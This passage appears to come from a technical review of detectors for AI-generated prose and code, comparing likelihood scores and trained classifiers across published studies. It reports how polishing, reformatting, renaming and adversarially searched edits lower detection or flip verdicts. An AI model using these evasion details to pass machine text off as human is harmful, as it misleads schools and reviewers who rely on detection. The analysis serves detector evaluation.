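The effect of the number of passes is harder to isolate. The two studies with three passes also used different generators, text lengths and detectors from the single-pass studies, and neither ran Binoculars on long texts after one, two and three passes. The evidence supports only the conclusion that three passes didn't defeat the trained detectors in these tests.

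All of these paraphrasers are general-purpose models or research tools, and software built and tuned to evade detectors can still be far more effective.

### Human text polished by a model

Many people write a text themselves and then ask a chat model to correct it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 texts that people wrote before language models became widespread, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Five models polished each text in eleven ways, from "extremely minor" changes to a major rewrite. Saha and Feizi discarded versions that strayed too far from the original meaning, which left 14,713 polished texts.

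GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann and colleagues that uses how highly a model ranks each word, flagged 6.8% of the original texts and 40.9% after extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Across polishing models, the rate ranged from 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3 to 52.3% for Llama2-7B. But 104 of the 300 Llama2-7B versions are missing from the comparison, so the models were not all judged on the same texts.

In one of the examples, GPT-4o edited a blog post about moving house. It added a few commas, capitalised "wednesday", changed "better then i expected" to "better than I expected", and put film titles between asterisks. A copy editor would have made most of the same changes, and they tend to make a text more predictable whether a person or a model makes them.

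When asked for "extremely minor" changes, GPT-4o produced versions that differed from the originals in about 20% of their distinct words, while Llama-3.1-70B's differed in about 9%. When told to change only 1% of the words, GPT-4o changed about 3% of the distinct words, and GLTR still flagged 26.9% of the results.

That last figure is surprisingly high. Changing 1% of a 150-word text means changing one or two words, which can hardly affect how many words a model ranks highly. Either many of the human texts were just short of the threshold, or GPT-4o also changed spacing, line breaks or punctuation. Comparing its edits with the same corrections made by a person or a simple program would help to separate these explanations, but Saha and Feizi didn't do this.

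Results from other detectors changed less. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 6% of the unpolished texts and about 10% after the 1% edits. It still flagged only 9.6% when the instruction was to change 75% of the words. A RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.7% of the texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. An operator therefore can't infer from a high score how much of a text a model has changed.

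Saha and Feizi chose each detector's threshold to give the best accuracy on 300 human and 300 machine texts, so most detectors had FPRs between 2% and 9% rather than a fixed 1%. The thresholds for two commercial products were very low, at 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero. At these thresholds, Pangram flagged 42.6% of the texts after extremely minor polishing by Llama2-7B, and GPTZero flagged 64.7%. These figures don't measure how often either product would flag the texts at its own settings, and both companies may have changed their models since.

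The problem also occurs with Arabic text and with detectors that don't use likelihood scores. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested language models as judges of Arabic articles. GPT-4o correctly classified 99.2% of the human articles before polishing, 95.3% after Llama-3 70B polished them at a 10% setting, and 87.0% at a 25% setting. When Mistral polished the articles at the 25% setting, GPT-4o still classified 97.3% correctly, so here too the choice of polishing model made a large difference.

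### What counts as a false positive

A flag on a polished essay is a false positive only if the essay still counts as human-written. Suppose 1,000 students each write an essay, and 300 of them then have a model make light corrections. A detector with GLTR's rates from the test above would flag about 48 of the 700 untouched essays and 123 of the 300 corrected ones.

If the school counts all 1,000 essays as human-written, all 171 of the detector's flags are false positives, and its FPR is 17%. If the school counts any text made with a model's help as AI-written, the same scores and flags give an FPR of 7%, because 123 of the flags are now correct, but the detector has also missed 177 essays.

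A third option is to treat edited text as a separate class. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares classifiers on human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, with 1,000 of each. All of them separated human from generated text with an accuracy of at least 92.8%. Edited text was harder, and no classifier was best at separating it from both human and generated text. The better of two versions of EditLens, a detector of AI editing, reached 93.1% on human against edited text but only 77.6% on edited against generated text. A logistic regression reached 69.8% and 93.2% on the same comparisons.

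*MixDetect* (2026) estimates the amount of AI editing word by word. It multiplies the share of the text a model touched by the intensity of the editing. A text with half of its words lightly edited, at an intensity of 0.2, gets the same total of 0.1 as a text with a tenth of its words completely replaced. The total rises after further AI editing, falls when a person edits machine text, and hardly changes when one person edits another's writing. *MixDetect* sorts texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with a macro-F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect.

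These are trained systems with a middle category, which a perplexity score lacks. A corrected human essay and a lightly disguised machine essay often get about the same score. An operator whose rules permit grammar correction by a model can at least include corrected human texts when setting the threshold. This keeps the FPR near its target for the writers the rules are meant to protect, but the stricter threshold will also miss more machine text.

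## Whether likelihood scores detect code from current models

The usual likelihood scores have an AUROC of about 0.5 on unedited files written by models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they separate human from machine code roughly as well as chance. A detector has to separate the two before a formatter's effect on its scores is worth testing. Otherwise, there is almost no separation for the edit to reduce, and a score that stays the same afterwards is not evidence in the detector's favour.

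### Why code carries less evidence than prose

Many tokens in a program follow from the grammar of the programming language or from the library the program uses. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Python line that begins `return tf.train.Feature(`. The code model CodeLlama gave the indentation a probability of 0.20 and `return` a probability of 0.31, but it gave `tf` and `.train` probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. The last two tokens contribute only 0.03 nats of the four tokens' total surprisal of 2.81 nats. Anyone calling this function has to type the same characters, so these two tokens reveal almost nothing about the author. Djire likewise notes that syntax narrows the differences in token probabilities that text detectors use.

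A simple model shows how much evidence this removes. Suppose that a share *f* of a file's N tokens are free choices and that the rest have a surprisal near zero. If human and machine authors differ by *d* nats on an average free token, the mean surprisals of their files differ by only *f* × *d*. The random variation also shrinks, but more slowly. With a standard deviation of σ for a free token:

separation in standard deviations = (*f* × *d*) / (σ × √(*f* / N)) = (*d* / σ) × √(*f* × N)

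If a fraction *f* of a file's N tokens are freely chosen, the file provides as much evidence as a text of *f* × N freely chosen tokens. For example, a 200-token function in which a quarter of the tokens are free provides about as much evidence as 50 tokens of prose.

The share of forced tokens also varies between files, and longer files don't remove this problem. Suppose free tokens average 3.3 nats of surprisal for human authors and 3.0 for models, and forced tokens average 0.05 for both. A human file with 70% forced tokens has a mean surprisal of 1.03, while a machine file with 60% forced tokens has a mean of 1.23. The human file would score as more machine-like because a larger share of its tokens is forced.

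Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT should handle boilerplate better than raw perplexity does, because they compare a token's actual surprisal with its expected surprisal, and both are low when the token is forced. But where the author had no choice of token, they still can't show whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### Six likelihood scores on current models

Xu and colleagues ran the largest test on recent generators, using human-written files from public repositories. For their basic condition, GPT-5.6 summarised each file as a specification. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.2 then wrote a new file from the specification without seeing the original, and each model wrote about a quarter of the new files. Xu and colleagues withheld the original because a model that sees it produces a rewrite, and a trained detector might then learn the traces of rewriting.

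The full test set has 2,541 human-written files and 11,773 AI-involved files, meaning a model wrote or changed some part of them. The table gives the range of results for six likelihood scores in each of the six conditions.

| Condition | What the model did | Files | AUROC, lowest to highest | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Wrote a file from a specification | 2,541 | 0.376–0.466 | 1.0% |
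| Unseen models | The same, using four other models | 2,541 | 0.397–0.477 | 0.8% |
| Full rewrite | Read the original and wrote its own version | 1,996 | 0.365–0.486 | 0.8% |
| Completion | Continued a human file from its first lines | 1,496 | 0.483–0.685 | 3.3% |
| Refactoring | Changed a human file in place | 1,899 | 0.471–0.530 | 0.5% |
| Infilling | Refilled gaps cut into a human file | 1,300 | 0.493–0.577 | 1.6% |

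The six scores are log-rank, LRR, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, DetectCodeGPT (the method of Shi and colleagues that inserts spaces and line breaks) and AIGCode Detector, an adaptation of DetectGPT to code. Averaged over the conditions, their AUROCs range from 0.475 to 0.518, and they detect between 0.3% and 0.9% of the AI-involved files at a 1% FPR, less than the 1% that flagging files at random would detect. The result for AIGCode Detector is the least certain, because Xu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of its formula that the original paper left out.

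In the first three conditions, where a model wrote the whole file, every AUROC is below 0.5, so the human files were generally more predictable than the model's. Flagging unpredictable files instead would still detect model code poorly. The best AUROC would be 0.635, for Fast-DetectGPT on full rewrites, and the reversed rule would fail on completions, where Fast-DetectGPT reaches 0.685 in the normal direction. An operator can't tell in advance which kind of file they have, so they wouldn't know which rule to apply.

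Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification method, in which the model writing the code never sees the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores perform just as badly on full rewrites, where the model did see it. File preparation may also have contributed. The specification method removes licence headers and unused code from the machine-written files. A licence header is standard text that a language model predicts almost perfectly, so human files that kept theirs would have a lower average surprisal. The scoring models may also have seen some of the public human files during training. Neither possibility has been tested directly.

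The human and machine files differed in ways that a classifier could learn. DroidDetect, a trained code detector, had an average AUROC of 0.801 and caught 36.1% of the AI-involved files.

### A ratio between two adapted models

The method that Xu and colleagues propose still uses token probabilities, but it compares two versions of one small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. They keep the model's own weights fixed and train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter learns to predict the next token in 6,001 machine-written files, and the other does the same for 6,001 human files. Neither learns to classify anything. The score is the average difference between their log-probabilities:

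ratio score = (1/N) × Σ [ log p_machine(token *t*) − log p_human(token *t*) ]

A high score means the model trained on machine code predicts the file better than the one trained on human code. The average AUROC is 0.838, and the TPR at 1% FPR is 47.1%. A conventional classifier built on the same model and trained on the same files reaches 0.808 and 30.5%, so the gain doesn't come only from labelled examples.

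The ratio is the sum of two differences, each measured against the base model (the original model without an adapter). Xu and colleagues tested the two differences separately.

| Score | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the machine adapter | 0.522 | 0.5% |
| Machine adapter minus base model | 0.773 | 18.9% |
| Base model minus human adapter | 0.506 | 1.0% |
| Machine adapter minus human adapter | 0.838 | 47.1% |

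The third row alone is no better than chance, yet adding it to the second more than doubles the TPR because it works as a correction. Training on any collection of source files makes some files easier to predict regardless of who wrote them, such as those with a common, repetitive structure. The machine adapter's improvement over the base model reflects both this general effect and authorship. The human adapter's improvement contains much the same general effect, so subtracting it leaves mostly the effect of authorship.

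Four invented files make this concrete. The values are mean log-likelihoods per token, and "gain" means the improvement over the base model.

| File | Base model | Machine adapter | Human adapter | Machine gain | Human gain | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, repetitive | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.28 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Human, varied | −1.20 | −1.19 | −1.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
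| Machine, repetitive | −0.45 | −0.29 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | +0.04 |
| Machine, varied | −1.30 | −1.23 | −1.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 | +0.04 |

Each of the four pairs contains one human and one machine file. The machine adapter's log-likelihood orders two pairs correctly, which is chance level, because it mostly separates repetitive files from varied ones. The machine gain orders three correctly but places the repetitive human file above the varied machine file. The human gain is identical for both authors, so it can't rank them. Subtracting the human gain from the machine gain orders all four pairs correctly.

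The real differences are just as small. On the calibration files, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was a ratio score of 0.0116, so the machine adapter has to give each token a probability about 1.2% higher on average for a file to be flagged. Ordinary perplexity varies too much to show a difference of that size.

The ratio must be trained on labelled files that resemble the ones it will check. It caught 80.1% of files from four models that were absent from its training data, but those files were generated with the same specification method as the training files. Results on other collections were much weaker. On DroidCollection, a public set of code from 43 generators, none of the detectors compared caught more than 14.5% of generated files at a 1% false-positive rate without further training. After training on that collection, the ratio caught 87.0%. Its false-positive rate held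 up better on other data. At the threshold set for 1%, it flagged 0.60% of the human files from repositories created before 2022. Part of its signal comes from comments, which programmers can easily delete.

### Files with both human and machine code

The average TPR of 47.1% combines very different results for fully machine-written files and mixed files. The last column below shows results for a version that estimates a probability for each eight-line block, taking the surrounding blocks into account, and then averages these probabilities over the file.

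| Condition | AUROC, ratio | TPR, ratio | TPR, eight-line blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.964 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Unseen models | 0.969 | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Full rewrite | 0.972 | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Completion | 0.711 | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| Refactoring | 0.810 | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| Infilling | 0.601 | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Detectors lose accuracy on files that mix human and model code partly because the score is averaged over all the tokens. If a model generated a fifth of the tokens, the file's average moves only a fifth of the way from the human level to the machine level. The inserted code is also harder to recognise on its own, because the model had the surrounding human code as context and copied its naming and layout.

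Xu and colleagues separated these effects by scoring only the machine-written lines and comparing them with the same lines of the human original. For completions and infilled files with typical machine segments of 25 lines or more, the AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.888. For segments of up to four lines, it rose only from 0.510 to 0.560, so even a reviewer who knew which lines to check would learn very little from their score.

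Scoring by blocks roughly doubles the detection rate for completions and infilling, but the block scores don't reliably show which lines a model wrote. At the thresholds chosen for marking individual passages, the detector flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks in the pre-2022 human files, and a single-line version flagged 17.3% of lines. At the block rate, a 200-line human-written file would have two or three flagged blocks on average.

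In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) report a result that seems to favour perplexity on files that mix human and model-written code. They started with 4,814 Python files from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub code released in 2019. A language model picked out passages, replaced each with a comment describing its purpose, and then wrote new code from the comment. This worked with at least one of three models for 4,196 of the files, and models wrote 17% of the lines in the finished benchmark. On single lines, AIGCode Detector, which relies on perplexity, reached an F1 of up to 0.56, compared with 0.33 for DroidDetect, a trained detector.

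F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged lines that are machine-written) and recall (the share of machine-written lines that the detector flags). DroidDetect had a recall of 98.6% and a precision of 19.7%, which is roughly what a detector would get by flagging every line. Its F1 follows from these two numbers, but AIGCode Detector's reported F1 doesn't match its precision and recall. In one group of lines, a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.56 should give an F1 of 0.54, but the reported value is 0.46. AIGCode Detector's figures are most likely averages over the human and machine classes, where guessing scores about 0.5. If so, both tools were close to useless, and their F1 values aren't comparable.

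When Xu and colleagues ran both tools on the same benchmark, AIGCode Detector did better on single lines (AUROC 0.646 against 0.586) but worse on whole files (0.496 against 0.712). Log-rank had an AUROC of 0.007 on whole files, so reversing its scores would make it an almost perfect detector. It is hard to believe that log-rank could detect authorship that well when models wrote only about a sixth of the lines. The entirely human files probably differ from the mixed ones in some way unrelated to authorship, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the human files contain more boilerplate.

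### Why earlier results look better

Older studies often found that perplexity could detect machine-generated code, and an obvious reason is that the generators were older and smaller. Shi and colleagues first tested DetectCodeGPT on code from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. *One Size Does Not Fit All* shows a function from one such model that doesn't follow the prompt, and notes that few developers would use such code, even though it is easy to detect.

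Pordanesh, Bukhari and colleagues repeated the test in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 6,000 Python problems. They found lower accuracy than the original paper reported and suggest the larger generators as a possible cause. The next table compares their results with those of two other studies.

| Source | Human code | Generators | Score | AUROC |
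|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Size Does Not Fit All* | Contest solutions, eight languages | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3.1 | Perplexity-based methods | 0.80–0.82 |
| Pordanesh and colleagues | Contest solutions, Python | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DetectCodeGPT | 0.51–0.73 |
| Pordanesh and colleagues | GitHub functions, Python | The same three | DetectCodeGPT | 0.63–0.72 |
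| Xu and colleagues | Repository files, many languages | Recent models, including Claude Opus 5 | Six likelihood scores | 0.475–0.518 |

The generator can't explain the difference between the first two rows. Both studies used GPT-4o and took their contest problems from CodeNet, an IBM collection. DetectCodeGPT's AUROC on GPT-4o's Python solutions was 0.51, while the perplexity-based methods in the first row scored at least 0.80 for every generator.

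Programming language and choice of method probably account for much of this. *One Size Does Not Fit All* compares eight perplexity-based methods, the best of which reached 0.91 on C and C++. It calls perplexity unsuitable for high-level languages and short snippets, and it left out problems whose solutions were all shorter than 30 lines. Its human solutions include submissions that the contest judges rejected. Hasty or faulty contest code may well be less predictable than maintained code in a public repository, which would make human and AI code easier to separate.

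Xu and colleagues also ran their six scores on 20,000 files from *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which covers 77 generators, many of them older or smaller. DetectCodeGPT's AUROC was 0.703 on these files, compared with 0.518 on the files Xu and colleagues collected. Because the detectors were the same, much of the disagreement between studies comes from the collections of code rather than from mistakes in running the detectors. The comparison doesn't show whether the generators, the prompts or the selection of human files matters most, because all three differ between the two collections.

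Even an AUROC of 0.7 was of little practical use, because at a 1% FPR none of the six scores reached a TPR above 10.4% on this benchmark, the figure for Fast-DetectGPT. Orel and colleagues had themselves tested Fast-DetectGPT on programming languages and kinds of software that their trained detectors hadn't seen. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 values for human and machine code) was 45.0, higher than the best trained detector's 43.1 but lower than the 45.7 from random guessing.

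The trained detectors that Pordanesh and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. GPTSniffer had an AUROC of at least 0.95 when its training and test problems came from the same collection. When it was trained on one collection and tested on the other, its recall was 0.99 but its precision was about 0.50, so it flagged nearly all the code as AI-generated.

In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DetectCodeGPT with a published threshold on yearly snapshots of eight active repositories. It flagged 82% of the code in go-github and 57% in Guava as LLM-generated as of October 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. No one has labelled this code by author, but most of those flags are almost certainly false.

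By October 2025, the flagged shares had fallen to 70% and 38%, although developers were using language models far more. Ji and colleagues suggest that newer models may write code that looks more human, and that repetitive or template-based code may have caused many of the early flags. In go-github, 62% of the flagged samples they categorised were tests, and 98% of the flagged files contained passages that also appeared in other files in the repository. Programmers have few choices to make when writing these kinds of files.

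## What reformatting, renaming and refactoring do to scores for code

How much an edit changes a likelihood score depends first on whether it changes the tokens that differ between human and machine code. Running a formatter can move a single file's score across a detection threshold, even when the score can't separate human code from machine code in general. Scores separate code from older or smaller generators more clearly from human code, so edits can reduce that separation more.

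### Which tokens carry the difference

Shi and colleagues measured this for Python using 10,000 human-written functions from CodeSearchNet. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama write a new body for each function from its signature and comment, then averaged the log-likelihood for each kind of token. In the table, the gap is the machine average minus the human average, so a larger gap means the machine tokens were more predictable relative to the human ones. A higher temperature makes the model choose less probable tokens more often.

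| Kind of token | Human code | Machine code, temperature 0.2 | Gap at 0.2 | Gap at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | −2.74 | −1.13 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| Comments | −3.03 | −1.50 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Operators | −1.84 | −0.94 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Literals (numbers, strings) | −1.36 | −0.51 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Keywords | −2.13 | −1.70 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Identifiers | −0.87 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| All tokens | −1.66 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

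The two largest gaps are in whitespace and comments, which a programmer can usually change without changing what the program does. Identifiers have the smallest gap, although renaming variables is probably the first way most people would think of to disguise code. Most occurrences of a name repeat one from a few lines earlier, so they are easy to predict in anybody's code.

The whitespace gap of 1.61 per token overstates how much a formatter can reduce the overall gap, because whitespace is only part of a file. If 15% of the tokens in both classes are whitespace, they contribute 0.15 × 1.61 = 0.24 to the overall gap of 0.83. A formatter that made whitespace equally predictable in both classes would then leave a gap of about 0.59. Raising the generator's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the gap more, to 0.29, without any editing.

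These figures come from one small generator and one language. CodeLlama apparently also served as the scoring model, which tends to widen such gaps.

### DetectCodeGPT and code that a formatter has already tidied

Shi and colleagues built DetectCodeGPT on the whitespace result. It adapts DetectGPT's test with altered copies in four steps:

1. Choose at random whether a copy gets extra spaces or extra line breaks.
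2. For spaces, pick half of the places where a space could go and insert a random number at each, three on average. For line breaks, pick half of the lines and insert two after each on average.
3. Repeat this until there are 50 copies.
4. Divide the average log-rank of the copies by the log-rank of the original.

A high ratio suggests machine-written code, because random whitespace disturbs a regular layout more than an irregular one. The method also avoids a problem with copies made by having a model fill in gaps. The model can easily insert the wrong variable and break the program, which makes the copy less probable whether a person or a machine wrote the original.

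On functions that CodeLlama wrote at temperature 0.2 for prompts from The Stack, another public code collection, the same kind of ratio had an AUROC of 0.544 with gap-filled copies and 0.885 with whitespace copies. Copies that changed only line breaks gave 0.870. Plain log-rank, which needs no copies, did almost as well as the whitespace ratio, at 0.879. The whitespace ratio had a larger advantage across all 24 combinations of generator, temperature and collection, with 0.831 against 0.772 for log-rank.

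The examples that Shi and colleagues print show that the detector relies on inconsistent spacing and blank lines to recognise human code. It correctly recognised one human function with blank lines between only some blocks, and another with spaces around only some operators. It wrongly flagged a third human function, which had consistent spacing and blank lines. A formatter would make the spacing and blank lines in functions like the first two consistent too.

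If a formatter has run on both human and machine code, its rules determine most of the whitespace. Human functions become more regular, and the random insertions disturb them as much as any tidy file, so their ratios should rise. The ratios of machine functions that already followed the style should hardly change. If the threshold stays the same, the detector will probably raise more false flags and separate the two classes less well. This is an inference from how the score works, as nobody seems to have published the measurement. It also matters only for generators on which the detector already works.

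The reverse edit is just as easy. Removing the spaces around a few operators in a machine-written function gives it the irregular spacing that DetectCodeGPT treats as a sign of human authorship.

### Single edits measured in bits

The most detailed measurements for changes to expressions and names predate today's code generators. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* reports the effect of small edits in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats, and a token that becomes one bit more surprising has half its former probability. The researchers trained language models on popular GitHub projects, then made behaviour-preserving changes in other projects and compared surprisal before and after.

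The main model was a 6-gram, which predicts each token from the five before it. A second version added a cache of patterns from nearby code. The researchers checked some results with an LSTM, a small neural network that reads tokens in order. The table gives 95% intervals for the median rise in surprisal, in bits per token.

| Edit | Example | 6-gram | With cache | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap operands (Java) | `a * b` to `b * a` | 0.70 to 0.80 | 2.82 to 2.97 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
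| Flip a comparison (Java) | `a <= b` to `b >= a` | 1.17 to 1.22 | 1.91 to 1.96 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| Flip a comparison (Python) | the same | 1.68 to 1.76 | 1.38 to 1.46 | not tested |
| Add parentheses (Java) | `a + b * c` to `a + (b * c)` | 0.32 to 0.33 | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Remove parentheses (Java) | `a + (b * c)` to `a + b * c` | −0.03 to 0.01 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Shuffle names of one type (Java) | two integers trade names | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.97 | not tested |
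| Shuffle names across types (Java) | an integer and a string trade names | 1.61 to 1.73 | 2.23 to 2.33 | not tested |

Nearly every edit made the code more surprising to the models. The cache made the effect of swapping operands almost four times as large, presumably because programmers write the same expression in the same order throughout a project. Current scoring models also use the earlier part of the file as context, so the cache column may be the better guide to how their scores would change. But none of the models tested is a transformer like those detectors use today, so the effect sizes could differ a good deal.

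These averages also cover only the affected expressions, not whole files. They count only tokens that occur in both versions, so added parentheses are excluded. Flipping one Java comparison with four such tokens adds about 4.8 bits. In a file of 300 tokens, that raises the mean by 0.016 bits, which is too little for any detector to pick up. Renaming affects much more of a file. If half of a file's tokens lie in expressions that become 0.7 bits per token more surprising, the mean rises by 0.35 bits, or 0.24 nats. This equals the estimate above of how much a formatter could reduce CodeLlama's gap.

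Swapping operands in Java raised surprisal less when the original expression was already surprising. Each additional bit of surprisal in the original was associated with a rise that was 0.279 bits smaller. Synonyms have a similar effect on prose, raising surprisal more in predictable text. Part of the slope may be regression to the mean, because an expression whose score is unusually high by chance will tend to score lower after any change.

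Individual changes vary widely around the medians. Removing the parentheses in `time / (1000.0)` lowered the surprisal by 13.9 bits, since hardly anyone puts a lone number in parentheses. Removing them around a bit shift raised it by 11.3 bits, since programmers like to make the order of operations explicit there. These are among the most extreme cases, but they show why we can't predict whether removing redundant parentheses will raise or lower the surprisal of a particular file.

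Shuffling names is also a poor model of ordinary renaming, because it can swap the names of a counter and a limit, while programmers usually rename variables to make the names fit better. In the same study, sixty people who had passed a short Java test chose between two equivalent versions of a line, and 62% of the time they picked the one that was more predictable under the 6-gram model. This is some evidence that someone who edits for readability will lower the surprisal somewhat more often than raise it. For pairs that differed by added parentheses, the majority picked the more predictable version in only half of them.

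### Comments and layout in a trained likelihood ratio

Most of the evidence from current generators comes from Xu and colleagues, whose score is a trained ratio that compares a model adapted to machine-written code with one adapted to human-written code. They recalculated the score using only some of each file's tokens.

| Tokens in the score | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.837 | 47.1% |
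| All except comments | 0.802 | 21.4% |
| Comments only | 0.787 | 22.9% |
| Code only | 0.744 | 6.4% |

Scoring only the comments catches slightly more machine-written files at the strict threshold than scoring everything else in the file. The last row presumably also leaves out whitespace, which would explain why it is so far below the second row.

This result is only limited evidence of what happens when a programmer deletes comments. Xu and colleagues set a new threshold for each row, so the table doesn't show how many files the old threshold would flag. Leaving comments out of an average is also not quite the same as deleting them, because deleting a comment removes a description of the code below it, which may make that code's tokens harder to predict.

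Layout matters less to this detector. Xu and colleagues tested two levels of reformatting, both of which only delete or merge whitespace. The light version, which unifies line endings, strips trailing spaces and reduces several blank lines to one, lowered the average AUROC from 0.838 to 0.828. The heavy version, which removes nearly all formatting, lowered it by 3.5 points. The largest drop, from 0.810 to 0.741, was for human files that a model had refactored. For files with machine-filled gaps, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.601 to 0.619.

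A real formatter is between the two versions in strength, but it also adds spaces and line breaks, which neither version does, so the results only loosely bound the role of layout. A second experiment supports the same reading. A simple classifier that used only nine whitespace statistics had an average AUROC of 0.60, with 0.64 to 0.67 on files that a model had written completely and 0.50 on files with filled gaps.

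Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, give whitespace a much larger role. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on hand-made features of 500,000 code samples. It had an F1 of 0.971 on 100,000 further samples from the same benchmark. Its most useful features were the average number of leading spaces, the average number of leading tabs, the share of blank lines and the estimated depth of the syntax tree. A formatter can change the first three in one pass, for example by turning every tab into four spaces.

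The two results are compatible because whitespace can be a strong clue in one collection and a weak one in another. In a collection where it is strong, the human files may come from projects that use tabs and the machine files from models that use spaces. Nirob and colleagues did not score their samples again after formatting them, so it is unknown how much formatting would weaken their detector. The ranking of its features suggests that the effect could be large.

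Detectors also vary in how much they depend on comments. In *CoDet-M4*, Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) removed all comments and docstrings from about 500,000 samples before training. Their best classifier still reached an F1 of 98.7% on test code from the same sources and generators. A detector trained without comments learns other clues, which remain when comments are deleted.

The same classifier did worse on mixed code. Orel and colleagues tested it on about 2,000 samples in which a model had filled gaps in existing code or rewritten it, and it detected roughly 65% of them. They report a recall of 33%, but that figure appears to average in a zero for the human class, which had no samples, and so is half the true recall.

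### When a model does the refactoring

Programmers increasingly use language models to rename and restructure code, and the models make many kinds of edit in one pass. *CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of rewriting in ten programming languages. Ten models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote files from summaries of 10,000 human files. The models then rewrote the generated files, following instructions to change names, formatting, logic, expressions and literals and to insert redundant code.

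Most of the ten detectors lost more accuracy on code from a generator they had not been trained on than on code the familiar generator had written and then rewritten. Log-rank and Binoculars lost more from the rewriting, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the two scores' sensitivity to individual tokens. Another likely reason is that only the threshold for these scores depends on the training files, so a change of generator affects them less.

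The test edits only the machine-written files, so it can't show whether rewriting the human files would have changed their scores as much. It also doesn't separate the effect of new names from that of new logic. Moreover, refactoring normally removes redundant code.

Xu and colleagues had models refactor human-written files in place, mostly in short stretches with a median of two lines, and compared them with a pool of unedited human-written files. The six likelihood scores barely separated the two groups, with AUROCs near 0.5, and refactored files were no more likely to be flagged than unedited ones.

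Xu and colleagues count the refactored files as AI-involved, so this result is a failure by their standard, but it is good news for a company that lets its programmers refactor with a model. The trained ratio would cause such a company more trouble because it flagged nearly a third of these files. An AUROC near 0.5 describes only the two groups as wholes. Scores for individual files may have moved in both directions, and the verdict could still change for a file that starts close to the threshold.

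### Trained classifiers can reverse their verdict

Small edits can also reverse the output of trained classifiers. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* gives two examples for the classifier CodeGPTSensor.

CodeGPTSensor classified a machine-written Java method that copies part of an array as machine-written with 99.99% confidence. After its `for` loop was changed to an equivalent `while` loop, the detector classified it as human-written with 99.90% confidence. For a second method, which combines several byte arrays, renaming the inner loop's counter from `j` to `n` changed the classification from machine-written with 99.99% confidence to human-written with 99.95% confidence. High confidence therefore does not mean that a classification will stay the same after an edit.

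A search program picked these edits to fool the classifier, so an ordinary rename would rarely have such an effect. The program hides each name in turn to see which ones affect the classifier's output, has a code model suggest 40 replacements, and combines new names with rewritten loops and branches. Over many rounds, it keeps the variants that best combine small, natural-looking changes with a drop in the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The next table shows the classifier's performance on functions edited this way.

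| Language | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, edited | Recall, edited | Precision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.967 | 0.325 | 0.065 | 0.785 |
| Python | 0.992 | 0.260 | 0.694 | 0.293 |

The accuracies are similar, but the classifier makes different kinds of errors in the two languages. It missed more than 90% of the edited machine-written functions in Java but still caught 69% of them in Python, so most of its Python errors must be human-written functions flagged as machine-written. The three figures for edited Python code are consistent only if about 37% of the test functions were machine-written and the classifier flagged nearly every human-written one. For Java, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 4%.

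Edits that preserve a program's behaviour can make human-written code look machine-written as thoroughly as they can do the reverse. These results are worst cases for one classifier, and a version of it trained on such edits is much more robust to them.

### One function through four edits

The following Java function counts how many numbers in a list exceed a limit. Its author wrote it quickly.

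```java
static int cnt(int[] a,int k){
    int c=0; // how many above k
    for(int i=0;i<a.length;i++){ if(k<a[i]) c=c+1; }
    return c;
}
```

A programmer runs a formatter, deletes the comment, gives the variables better names and finally simplifies the loop. The result does the same job:

```java
static int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int value : values) {
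        if (value > limit) count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

The table lists the edits in that order. It gives the expected direction of each score change, based on the mechanisms and measurements above, but results may differ for a particular scoring model.

| Edit | Tokens that change | Mean surprisal | What could reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 19 new spaces, two new line breaks and their indentation | Probably falls | An unusual house style |
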